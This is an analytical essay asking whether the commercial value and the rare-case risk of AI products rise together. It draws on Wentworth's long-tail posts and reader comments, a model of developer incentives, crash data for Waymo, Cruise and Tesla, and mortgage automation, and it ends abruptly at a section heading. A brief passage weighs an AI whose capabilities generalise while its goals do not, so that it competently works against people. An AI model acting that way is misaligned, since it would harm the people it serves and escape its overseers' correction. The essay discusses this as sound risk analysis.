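# Do the Economic Value and the Tail Risk of an AI Technology Rise Together?

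## What a value tail and a risk tail are

Many AI systems handle ordinary situations well and rare ones badly, and how much this matters depends on the product. Suppose a self-driving car drives safely on 99 trips out of 100 but needs a human to prevent an accident on the hundredth. In *Value of the Long Tail* (2020), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), guessed that such a car would be worth less than 10% as much as one that never needs help, and maybe less than 1%.

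A technology's *value tail* is the part of its economic value that it gains only when it also handles rare situations well. Wentworth guesses that nearly all of a self-driving car's value is in this tail. A technology's *risk tail* is the part of its expected harm that comes from rare events, whether many different small ones or a few very large ones. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a product's two tails overlap, a company that pursues profit will also remove the danger without being forced to. If they don't overlap, the company can stop improving the product once it sells well, while it is still dangerous.

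### Why value can sit in rare cases

Wentworth's guess rests on the driver's time, which is the main thing a self-driving car could save. Wentworth estimates the saving at one extra hour every weekday for each worker in the United States, roughly the average round-trip commute. But nobody knows beforehand which trip will go wrong, so someone has to sit alert behind the wheel on all hundred trips, and the hour is lost anyway. Features such as automatic emergency braking, parking assistance and cruise control still have real value, but it is small compared with the hour.

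Wentworth's percentages come from intuition, not measurement. The mechanism is more solid, and it also appears outside driving. Wentworth first saw it at a mortgage start-up, where about 90% of the approval conditions were easy enough to automate but most loans still needed a person. Sometimes, though, one person can oversee many machines and step in when one gets stuck, and then automating 90% of the work may well save about 90% of the labour. *Value of the Long Tail* gives two reasons why this arrangement can fail. The person may have to react faster than someone who was looking elsewhere can, as when a car is about to crash. Or they may need to understand the whole case before they can help with any part of it, and understanding the case was most of the work to begin with.

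One reader of the post wrote that a human who only takes over occasionally gets out of practice, and so is least fit to act in the rare moments that matter. This problem bears on danger more than on value. If so, the 99% car is a poor product that also has a weak safety system, because it relies on an out-of-practice driver. Another reader thought that automation can be imperfect as long as it is clearly better than the manual process on every measure, with far fewer mistakes and none of a kind that a human would never have made.

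Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, later used a similar idea to explain why self-driving had lagged behind image generation and language processing. Research benchmarks measure a model's average performance, but driving, like many other applications, requires more than a good average. When Vance wrote, Google had been working on self-driving for thirteen years and had still not deployed it at large scale.

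### Whether fixing problems one at a time can reach the tail

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth's follow-up to that post, also from 2020, argues that the obvious way to improve the 99% car, driving it around and fixing each problem that comes up, cannot capture most of the value when the value is in the tail. It offers two models, of which the first is weaker.

A hypothetical fire insurance company has revenue of $2.5 million a month. In most months claims are low, but about once a year they come to $5 million, and about once a decade to $25 million. In general, claims of around N million dollars arrive every N^1.5 months or so. Claims like these follow a power law, meaning the probability density of a claim of size x is proportional to 1/x^k for some fixed exponent k. The probabilities over all sizes have a finite total whenever k is above 1, so the distribution makes sense. The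 expected claim is the sum of each size times its probability. This amounts to summing 1/x^(k−1), which gives a finite total only when k is above 2. If k is above 1 and at most 2, the expected claim is infinite even though every claim is finite, so the company will eventually go broke whatever premium it charges.

Suppose the company now studies each big fire and finds a way to prevent others like it. Big fires have different causes from small ones, so each fix helps only with fires of about the same size. After some years the $5 million claims have almost vanished, and after some decades so have the $25 million claims. The company has eliminated 95% of its fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because the infinity came from enormous fires it has never seen. Wentworth adds that the company may even be worse off, because it has removed the mid-sized fires that served as warnings.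 One commenter questioned this, since small fires are unrelated to a supervolcano and preventing them removes no warning of one.

The infinite loss does not quite follow from the insurer's own numbers. If claims of N million dollars or more arrive once every N^1.5 months, the exponent k is 2.5 and the expected claim is finite. The expected claim is infinite only if k itself is 1.5. Assuming the company pays at least $1 million every month, claims above $5 million would then arrive in almost half of all months, instead of once a year. With k at 2.5 and the same minimum, expected claims are $3 million a month and the company loses half a million. Fires that cost between $5 million and $25 million account for about $0.74 million of the expected claims, so preventing those fires would make the company profitable. Under the frequencies that Wentworth gives, fixing problems as they come up therefore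 works rather well, and it fails only if the tail is somewhat heavier. The company could hardly tell which kind of tail it has from a few years of claims.

Commenters on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* also objected that real losses have a ceiling. One estimated that if every building the insurer covers burned down, the bill might be $10 billion, a loss that would occur once in a million months, or about 83,000 years, under the post's formula. Another pointed out that insurance policies have limits. Claims can fit a power law at every size observed and then stop above some larger size, so anyone who applies the power law to very large events has to show that it holds there.

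The objection is right that any ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but the loss can still be large. With k at 1.5 and a ceiling of $10 billion, expected claims are still about $200 million a month. A ceiling on what the company pays also doesn't limit the damage. Wentworth remarks that an insurer might pass the most extreme losses in its tail to the government. The fires would still do the same damage, but other people would pay for it. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who make, sell or use the product.

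Wentworth accepted that real events are bounded in size, with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) as the main exception. In the post's other model, which covers most technologies, the trouble comes from the sheer number of unrelated rare failures, each with serious but limited consequences. Once engineers have fixed a car's simple faults, the faults that remain arise from interactions among half a dozen subsystems. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in some new way, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places for a problem to occur, and fixing one does nothing for the rest. The trillion is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still far too many to work through one by one. If 30% of the car's failures are of this sort, as Wentworth supposes,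 patching reduces the failure rate from one in 100 trips to about one in 330, but no further.

A commenter answered that a large number of possible failures doesn't make any of them likely. The cars of the time failed in plainer ways, for instance when the software mistook a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers with problems like that had not yet started on the long tail. Both points can be true. Patching will eventually work if a few thousand kinds of failure make up nearly all of the probability, but not if the probability is spread thinly over a billion kinds.

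Wentworth said that people "basically never" build highly reliable, complex software by starting with a buggy version and fixing problems until they stop coming. Engineers who need that reliability write formal specifications and proofs of correctness, and design tests to break the system. The commenter replied that the big technology companies do start with buggy software and fix it, and that they have captured a great deal of value. Wentworth agreed, and said that their products are full of bugs and can tolerate them. If one bug in a hundred at Google or Facebook killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the company out of business years ago.

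This exchange is more useful than the insurance company example. Patching works well for a product that people will buy with bugs in it, so we need to know how reliable a given product has to be before people want it.

### The reliability threshold

The commenter who had brought up the technology companies offered a model of this. A system's *failure rate* is the share of uses in which it does something seriously wrong. Buyers often insist on a low failure rate because even one failure may be unacceptable, as in a car. A low rate may also still mean many failures at scale. If cars broke down once every 10,000 miles, many people would have several breakdowns a year. Or other people may want to build on the product, which they cannot do if it fails too often. The commenter would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save a piece of work.

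In each case there is a *reliability threshold*, a failure rate below which the product becomes worth buying for a given purpose. Hardly anyone buys the product until its failure rate falls below that threshold. Sales then begin, and some of the revenue goes into lowering the failure rate further. "The value is in the long tail" then means that the threshold is very low and that reaching it takes more effort than people expect. Testing and fixing may still be enough to reach the threshold, which varies from one field to another. Wentworth agreed and said that the commenter had put it better than he had.

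The threshold need not be sharp. The commenter gave a made-up example in which a product gets 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. Multiplying each share by its failure rate gives about 0.001%, 0.005% and 0.001%, a result the thread does not discuss.

| Failure rate | Share of the potential market | Uses, out of a million possible | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
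| 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 500,000 | 50 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 990,000 | about 10 |

The first tenfold improvement makes each use ten times safer, but total failures rise fivefold because so many more people use the product. Whether the world is worse off depends on what those people did before, since human drivers also crash. The next tenfold improvement brings total failures back to their original number. A further one, to a failure rate of 0.0001%, would prevent about nine of the ten remaining failures, but it could win only the last 1% of the market. The developer therefore gains many sales by getting past the threshold and very few by improving safety further.

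### The doubt that the two tails go together

Up to this point the thread had mostly treated value and risk as a pair. A reader, Asya Bergal, questioned this in comments on LessWrong, the forum that carried the posts, which collects them under *All of abergal's Comments + Replies*. Bergal liked the post but saw no intuitive reason why value tails and risk tails should go together. Bergal believed self-driving cars were illegal at the time, largely because of their unresolved tail risks, but could imagine people using them anyway if they wouldn't be caught. An unsafe car would then be worth something to its user, so the law might create part of what looks like a value tail. Bergal also worried about similar products that are harder to regulate.

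Wentworth agreed with the doubt. He wrote that when people know a field has a large risk tail, they tend to set up regulation and liability, which turn the risk tail into a value tail. On his view, the main purpose of liability law, in its ideal form, is to make someone who can reduce a risk pay for it. Where the law works, the developer of a dangerous product has a financial reason to handle the rare cases. That reason can exist even when no outsider is injured. When Bergal asked about trading bots, Wentworth pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that a single software error ruined in 2012.

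Wentworth named three kinds of case in which the tails come apart:

- The technology has a value tail and no particular risk attached to it.
- The technology has a risk tail that nobody knows about.
- Liability law does its job badly.

If a product has a value tail and no danger, nobody gets hurt whether or not its developer works on the rare cases. Unknown risks and bad liability law are more worrying, because they allow a product to sell widely while it is still dangerous. These two problems need different remedies, since developers don't know about the danger in the first case and don't face consequences for it in the second.

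Wentworth did expect the tails to coincide for one technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what humans can do. He expected both its value and its risk to lie mainly in enormous numbers of corner cases, and thought alignment was plausibly the hardest part of unlocking most of its economic value. The commenter with the threshold model accepted this for "dumb mistakes" (the thread's term), some of them perhaps deadly, but resisted it for the danger of an AI that competently works against people. The commenter argued that a system would have to generalise very well to cause an existential catastrophe, since it could have no earlier one to learn from, and that a system that generalises that well should also cope with rare situations.

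The weak point, which the commenter raised and Wentworth endorsed, is that a system's capabilities may generalise well while its goals generalise badly. Wentworth argued that even unlimited data and computing power would only perfect a system's predictions, and would not fix the many cases in which an instruction fails to capture what people meant. He still put the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more. He also listed other ways things could turn out well, including alignment becoming plainly necessary for economic value. The two tails would then overlap in the case where it matters most. The thread includes an expectation that this will happen, but no evidence for or against it.

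### A developer's choice

A small model, which comes from neither Wentworth nor Bergal, helps to see when the tails overlap. A developer chooses the failure rate f of a product so as to make the following as large as possible:

V(f) − s·h·f − C(f)

V(f) is what the developer earns from a product with failure rate f, leaving out any effect of the harm the product does. It rises as f falls, steeply near a reliability threshold. C(f) is the cost of reaching that failure rate, which also rises as f falls. The harm per unit of failure rate is h, so the total expected harm is h·f. The *share of harm borne*, s, is the fraction of the harm that the developer pays for through its own losses, lost customers, damages or fines. It ranges from 0, when other people bear all the harm, to 1, when the developer pays for all of it.

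At the developer's best choice of f, the cost of removing a little more failure equals the extra sales this brings plus the developer's share of the harm it prevents, or −C′(f) = −V′(f) + s·h. Someone who cared about all the harm would replace s·h with h and keep improving the product for longer. Near a threshold, the sales term is so large that s hardly matters. Past the threshold, the sales term shrinks to almost nothing, and s·h is the developer's reason for any further work on the remaining danger.

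A developer far from a threshold gains almost nothing from the next small improvement but a great deal from a hundred of them. The condition can therefore hold at more than one failure rate, so the developer has to compare whole projects rather than single improvements.

Suppose a safety improvement, taken as a whole project, costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of expected harm. It is worth making even if it adds no sales. If it also opens the market for driverless travel to a car maker, that firm gains $900 million in sales and comes out $800 million ahead, even with s at zero. The firm therefore makes the improvement without outside pressure, and the public gets the added safety for free.

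The maker of a chatbot that already sells well would gain only $5 million in new sales from the same project, by handling rare bad conversations better. Its return is $5 million plus s times $300 million, where s is the share of the harm it bears. This exceeds the $100 million cost only if s is above 95/300, or about 32%. A firm that bears 10% of the harm would get back $35 million and leave the product as it is, while one that bears half would get back $155 million and make the improvement. In general, the improvement is profitable only if the share of harm the firm bears exceeds the cost minus the added sales, divided by the harm prevented.

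Wentworth's exceptions fit into this arithmetic. If a value tail carries no risk, h is close to zero. If liability law is bad, s is small. An unknown risk is harder to handle, because the developer acts on what it believes h to be. If the chatbot maker thinks the improvement would prevent $30 million of harm instead of $300 million, it expects a return of at most $35 million even when it bears all the harm, so it doesn't make the improvement. Raising s cannot help until someone discovers the danger.

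The model leaves out a lot. It keeps the number of users fixed, whereas in the threshold example failures multiply as more people use the product. It also treats harm as proportional to the failure rate, which fits many small accidents better than a few enormous ones.

### Accidents and misuse

The model's largest omission is *misuse*, which is harm that someone uses the system to cause. It covers only *accidents*, meaning harm that the user did not intend. Its f counts the times when a system does something seriously wrong, and competently helping a burglar may not count. Lowering f can even add to the harm from misuse, because a more reliable tool is also more reliable for the burglar. The *What's Hard About Long Tails?* thread does not discuss misuse. It separates an AI's mistakes from an AI acting against people of its own accord, but both count as accidents here because the user wanted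 neither.

Bergal asked whether the work that makes a given technology sell also makes it safe. A related question is whether, across different technologies, the ones worth most are also the ones that can do most harm. The answers to these questions may differ. A self-driving lorry is worth more than a spelling checker and is far more likely to kill someone, so value and danger rise together for that pair, but the lorry's maker may still have a strong commercial reason to remove the danger. In terms of the model, Bergal's question is about how earnings and harm change as a developer lowers f. The comparison across technologies is about whether products with a large V tend to have a large h, and it leaves open whether anyone will pay to lower f.

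## Self-driving cars: where the two tails largely coincide

Most of a self-driving car's value comes from not needing anyone to sit alert behind the wheel. A taxi company, for example, saves the driver's wages. But without a driver, any mistake that a driver would have caught can become a crash, so a company can get most of the value only after making such mistakes very rare.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains the levels engineers use to describe a car's automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the whole time. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, and needs no human supervision. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 taxis.

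Matching human drivers would probably not be enough for such a company. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities it serves have 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone is seriously hurt or dies. Its own taxis cover more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At the human rate, a fleet of that size would have such a crash about every eight days. Yet *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names two cases in which a single crash was enough to shut down a whole programme. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The other involved Waymo's former rival Cruise.

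### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, which works out to about three such crashes instead of 58. These figures cover every crash in which a Waymo made contact with something else, regardless of fault, and include injuries to people inside and outside the taxi.

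Nobody can observe how many crashes human drivers would have had, so the result depends heavily on how Waymo estimates it. The company divides the number of police-reported crashes in state records by the miles people drove in the same counties. It excludes freeways, where its taxis have driven little. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, it then weights each district by how much its taxis drive there.

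People also fail to report many crashes to the police, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for these. If it divides the reported rate by 0.68, the human rate rises by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The 95% figure for serious crashes does not include such an adjustment.

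Waymo still cannot match its driving to human driving by time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, either. The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person would.

Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has covered. Even if Waymo's taxis had been in only two or three, chance could explain the gap. Waymo instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging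 about deaths that humans cause, but the simulation leaves out any new kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

### The insurers' count

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published a comparison that uses a different method. It finds a smaller but still large advantage.

They began with the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates and dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or were barely crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, which left 736 crashes. Three researchers then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes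 or maybe for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles in that time, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The test of what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but any errors probably count against Waymo. Even among the crashes the researchers felt sure about, only 68% had any police involvement on record.

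| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes. In San Francisco, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is narrow mainly because the human crash rate there was only about half of Phoenix's, though Waymo also did somewhat worse than it did in Phoenix.

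Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' figure is 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city is 47% below the IIHS figure for humans. However, the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

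The IIHS comparison has biases of its own. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on different mixes of streets. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. An empty car has fewer people to injure, which helps explain the low injury rate but not the low crash rate.

The researchers are much less satisfied with the federal data than with Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, and among the operators of driverless cars only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. Companies often filed several reports on the same crash, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. Nearly all the written accounts had passages blacked out, and reading them one by one will become impossible as fleets grow. The IIHS's president, David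 Harkey, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Customers and regulators can hardly reward safety they cannot measure, so the lack of data also weakens companies' commercial reason to be safe.

### Koopman's edge cases

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, is less impressed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything that a car's training data lack or contain too little of, whether or not people would find it unusual. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data surely contain poles, people and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on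 how they are combined, and there are far too many combinations to collect.

Koopman adds that training a car on an edge case it has already failed to handle may not work. A school district tried to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses, but the effort failed. He suspects that systems trained as a single model, from camera image to steering, are hard to correct once they have learned a wrong behavior.

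When a robotaxi is unsure, it can ask a remote human assistant, for example, whether a traffic light is red. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not viable for general use without such help. For it to work, the car has to realise that it is confused, which machine learning is bad at. The assistant then has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and get the answer right. Koopman also worries that a whole fleet might call for help at once during a power cut or a hurricane.

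The crash totals bear on part of this argument because they include injuries from every cause, including causes nobody anticipated. If thousands of unsolved edge cases added up to a large danger on the streets where Waymo drives, it should have shown up in 271 million miles, and it has not. Koopman says the aim was always to catch enough edge cases that people are willing to live with the rest. He doubts that robotaxis have reached that point and thinks it is "easily a decade away". That looks too pessimistic for ordinary injuries on city streets.

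His worries about many cars failing together and about fleet growth are harder to dismiss. Years of good data could contain no such joint failure, and more cars in more cities will meet situations that the present fleet has not. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

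Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the others someone else drove into it in some other way. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it had usually been too cautious. One taxi that was not cleared for freeways strayed onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

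### Whether Waymo disproves the argument against patching

Waymo at first appears to be a counterexample to John Wentworth's claim that fixing problems one at a time cannot capture most of a self-driving car's value. It tested and corrected its car for more than a decade before opening it to the public, and its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

Besides patching, Waymo checks each new version of its software against set criteria and writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. Wentworth had said that builders of very reliable systems do this sort of thing. Waymo also reduced the tail risk by limiting where its cars drove, and for years it kept driverless cars off freeways.

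Wentworth argues that occasional human help fails partly because the human may have to react too quickly. A remote assistant has time to look around if the car can stop safely and wait, but stopping wasn't safe in the freeway crash near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Waymo's success therefore counts against the strong claim that testing and fixing cannot capture the value of a self-driving car. It is weaker evidence about whether software can handle a long tail of rare cases without people. The number of requests for human help per mile would be a useful test. If it keeps falling as the fleet grows, the software is handling more of the rare cases itself. If it levels off, people are still handling them, and the company will have to keep paying for more people as it adds cars.

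### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. The taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman's point about combinations applies here, because pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a collision but was dangerous with a person under the car.

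The way Cruise dealt with the authorities did at least as much to ruin the company as the crash did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits later in October and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this. The company stopped driverless operations the same month. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only cause, but by then Cruise had lost more than a year in its competition with Waymo.

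The fines were tiny compared with the loss of the business. The previous section's model of a developer's choice assumes that a company pays for at most all the harm it causes, but Cruise lost much more than that. A robotaxi company that expects the same treatment has a strong reason to prevent serious crashes even when it already has plenty of customers, because it can lose them all after one crash. This incentive works only if regulators find out what happened. Cruise might well have kept its permits if nobody outside the company had seen the full video.

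Cruise was not obviously more dangerous than Waymo, either. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes as possibly worth reporting to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo. They judged that the company's own car was probably the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they did not have its mileage.

### Selling the car while a human still watches

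Tesla instead offers Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which are Level 2 systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. According to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%*, FSD had 1.74 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. More than three quarters of the cars that Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription. These figures suggest that a significant part of the value of self-driving doesn't depend on removing the human.

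Many of these customers presumably like an easier drive, but some of the value may come from drivers who stop watching the road. This is close to Asya Bergal's scenario in which people use unsafe self-driving cars if nobody would catch them. The IIHS warns that drivers' attention fades because supervising a machine is monotonous, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. In Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, George McGee was reportedly looking for a dropped phone when his Tesla, which had Autopilot, hit a parked SUV at about 62 mph. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the SUV and severely injured her boyfriend.

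Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes one that killed a man in New Jersey. Federal filings in November 2026 listed three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Such reports do not establish that the system was to blame. After a Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

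Deaths also need to be compared with miles driven. Suppose each FSD subscriber drove 5,000 miles a year with the system on. Ordinary drivers would have about 190 fatal crashes over those combined miles, at the rate the IIHS researchers found for human drivers on city streets. We therefore can't tell from a handful of deaths with FSD switched on whether it makes driving more or less dangerous. Tesla's redactions in the federal records make this even harder to determine.

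There is better evidence that FSD fails in particular rare situations. It relies on cameras, and NHTSA has been examining crashes in fog, sun glare and dust since October 2024, after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The regulator has found evidence that the system can fail to detect that its cameras' view is impaired, or warn the driver too late, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 it moved the investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars, to a stage that Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as a sign that the problem may be real and significant. A second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, had 62 complaints by December 2025, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. A driverless taxi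 must handle rare cases like these before it can go into service, but Tesla could sell FSD without solving them because it had a human to fall back on.

Regulators have so far asked for warnings and better labels more than for a different product. NHTSA had Tesla recall nearly 2 million cars in 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a software update, and in late 2025 NHTSA was still checking whether it had worked, according to Jacobs's *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing*. California found the name "Autopilot" misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reports that Tesla stopped using the word in its marketing there and kept the licence.

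Lawsuits have cost Tesla more. In August 2025 a Miami jury found it 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash. The award was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. By then Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot cases, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In September it settled another before trial, over a fatal crash into a parked fire engine, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

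Tesla blames McGee's recklessness for the Key Largo crash. In November 2026 it was still asking an appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups told the court that the award could stifle innovation, and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The outcome matters a good deal for Tesla's incentives, because the award comes to about $140 for each current FSD subscriber with the punitive damages and about $24 without them.

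Buyers who feel misled have had less success. In October 2026 an appeal court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because the plaintiffs could not prove they had all seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

Tesla can argue in each of these crash cases that the driver should have been watching, and the Miami jury mostly agreed. Waymo cannot make that argument because its cars have no human driver. Having a driver lets Tesla sell a car that is not yet reliable enough to drive alone, and the driver takes a share of the blame when the car fails. Both effects weaken Tesla's incentive to fix the rare cases in the product it sells today.

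They have not removed those reasons altogether, because Tesla also wants the larger market that driverless cars would open. Its value of roughly $1.4 trillion rests partly on investors' hopes for self-driving cars, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. In September 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later, the regulator took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

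By the end of September, these robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without supervision, according to ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average less than half a serious crash over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would not yet show that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than people.

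## Mortgage approval and weather forecasting: value in rare cases with little added danger

As with self-driving, automated mortgage approval is worth much more once it handles the odd cases, but an error on a loan doesn't physically injure anyone. The start-up where John Wentworth worked wanted to give borrowers an answer on the spot. According to *Value of the Long Tail*, most applications had some oddity that prevented this, though no single oddity was very common. Examples included alimony, income from a side job, an ex-spouse on the title, and a roof repair in progress.

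Software that handles 90% of approval conditions can still leave most loans to people. Suppose each application has ten conditions, and the software has an independent 90% chance of handling each one. It can then finish only about 35% of applications by itself (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If it could handle 99% of conditions, it would finish about 90% of applications.

Most of the value lies in the tail only if the software leaves some work that requires a person and having one person oversee many cases doesn't help much. Wentworth thinks the second condition is more often the limiting one. Mortgage approval meets it because a person is too slow to give an instant answer and has to know the whole application to deal with any part of it. For example, a lender may need document A, B or C unless D applies, and accept B only if E is true and A is not.

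The threshold is less strict than in driving, though. Unlike a self-driving car, the software can often identify beforehand which cases it can't finish. The start-up could in principle have given instant answers to simple applications, though by Wentworth's account there were few. A lender can also set an odd application aside for a day without endangering anyone. Handing it to a person means the applicant no longer gets an instant answer, but it is a much better safety measure than asking a distracted driver to take the wheel.

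### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a lender approves a $400,000 loan, the borrower stops paying, and the house sells for $300,000. The lender loses $100,000 plus its costs and cannot lose much more than the loan. The borrower may lose the home and any savings put into it. Lenders often sell their loans to investors, but they may have to buy back a loan that broke the investor's rules. MBA Newslink's *AI-Powered Mortgage Lending Becomes ‘Table Stakes’ in 2026*, an editorial promoting the technology, presents automated checks as a way to reduce this risk. Lenders therefore have a financial reason to avoid bad loans even without pressure from a regulator.

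An unfair refusal mostly hurts the applicant, who may lose the house or pay more for a loan elsewhere. The lender loses only the profit on one loan, and it may never discover the mistake because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Since the lender bears a large share of the harm from bad loans but a small share of the harm from unfair refusals, commercial pressure does much less to correct the refusals.

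The applicant can at least try another lender. S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026) puts the two largest US lenders' market shares at 6.83% and 4.83%. A faulty model at the largest lender would affect about one dollar in fifteen of new mortgage lending, if no other lender used the same model.

### How far lenders have automated approval

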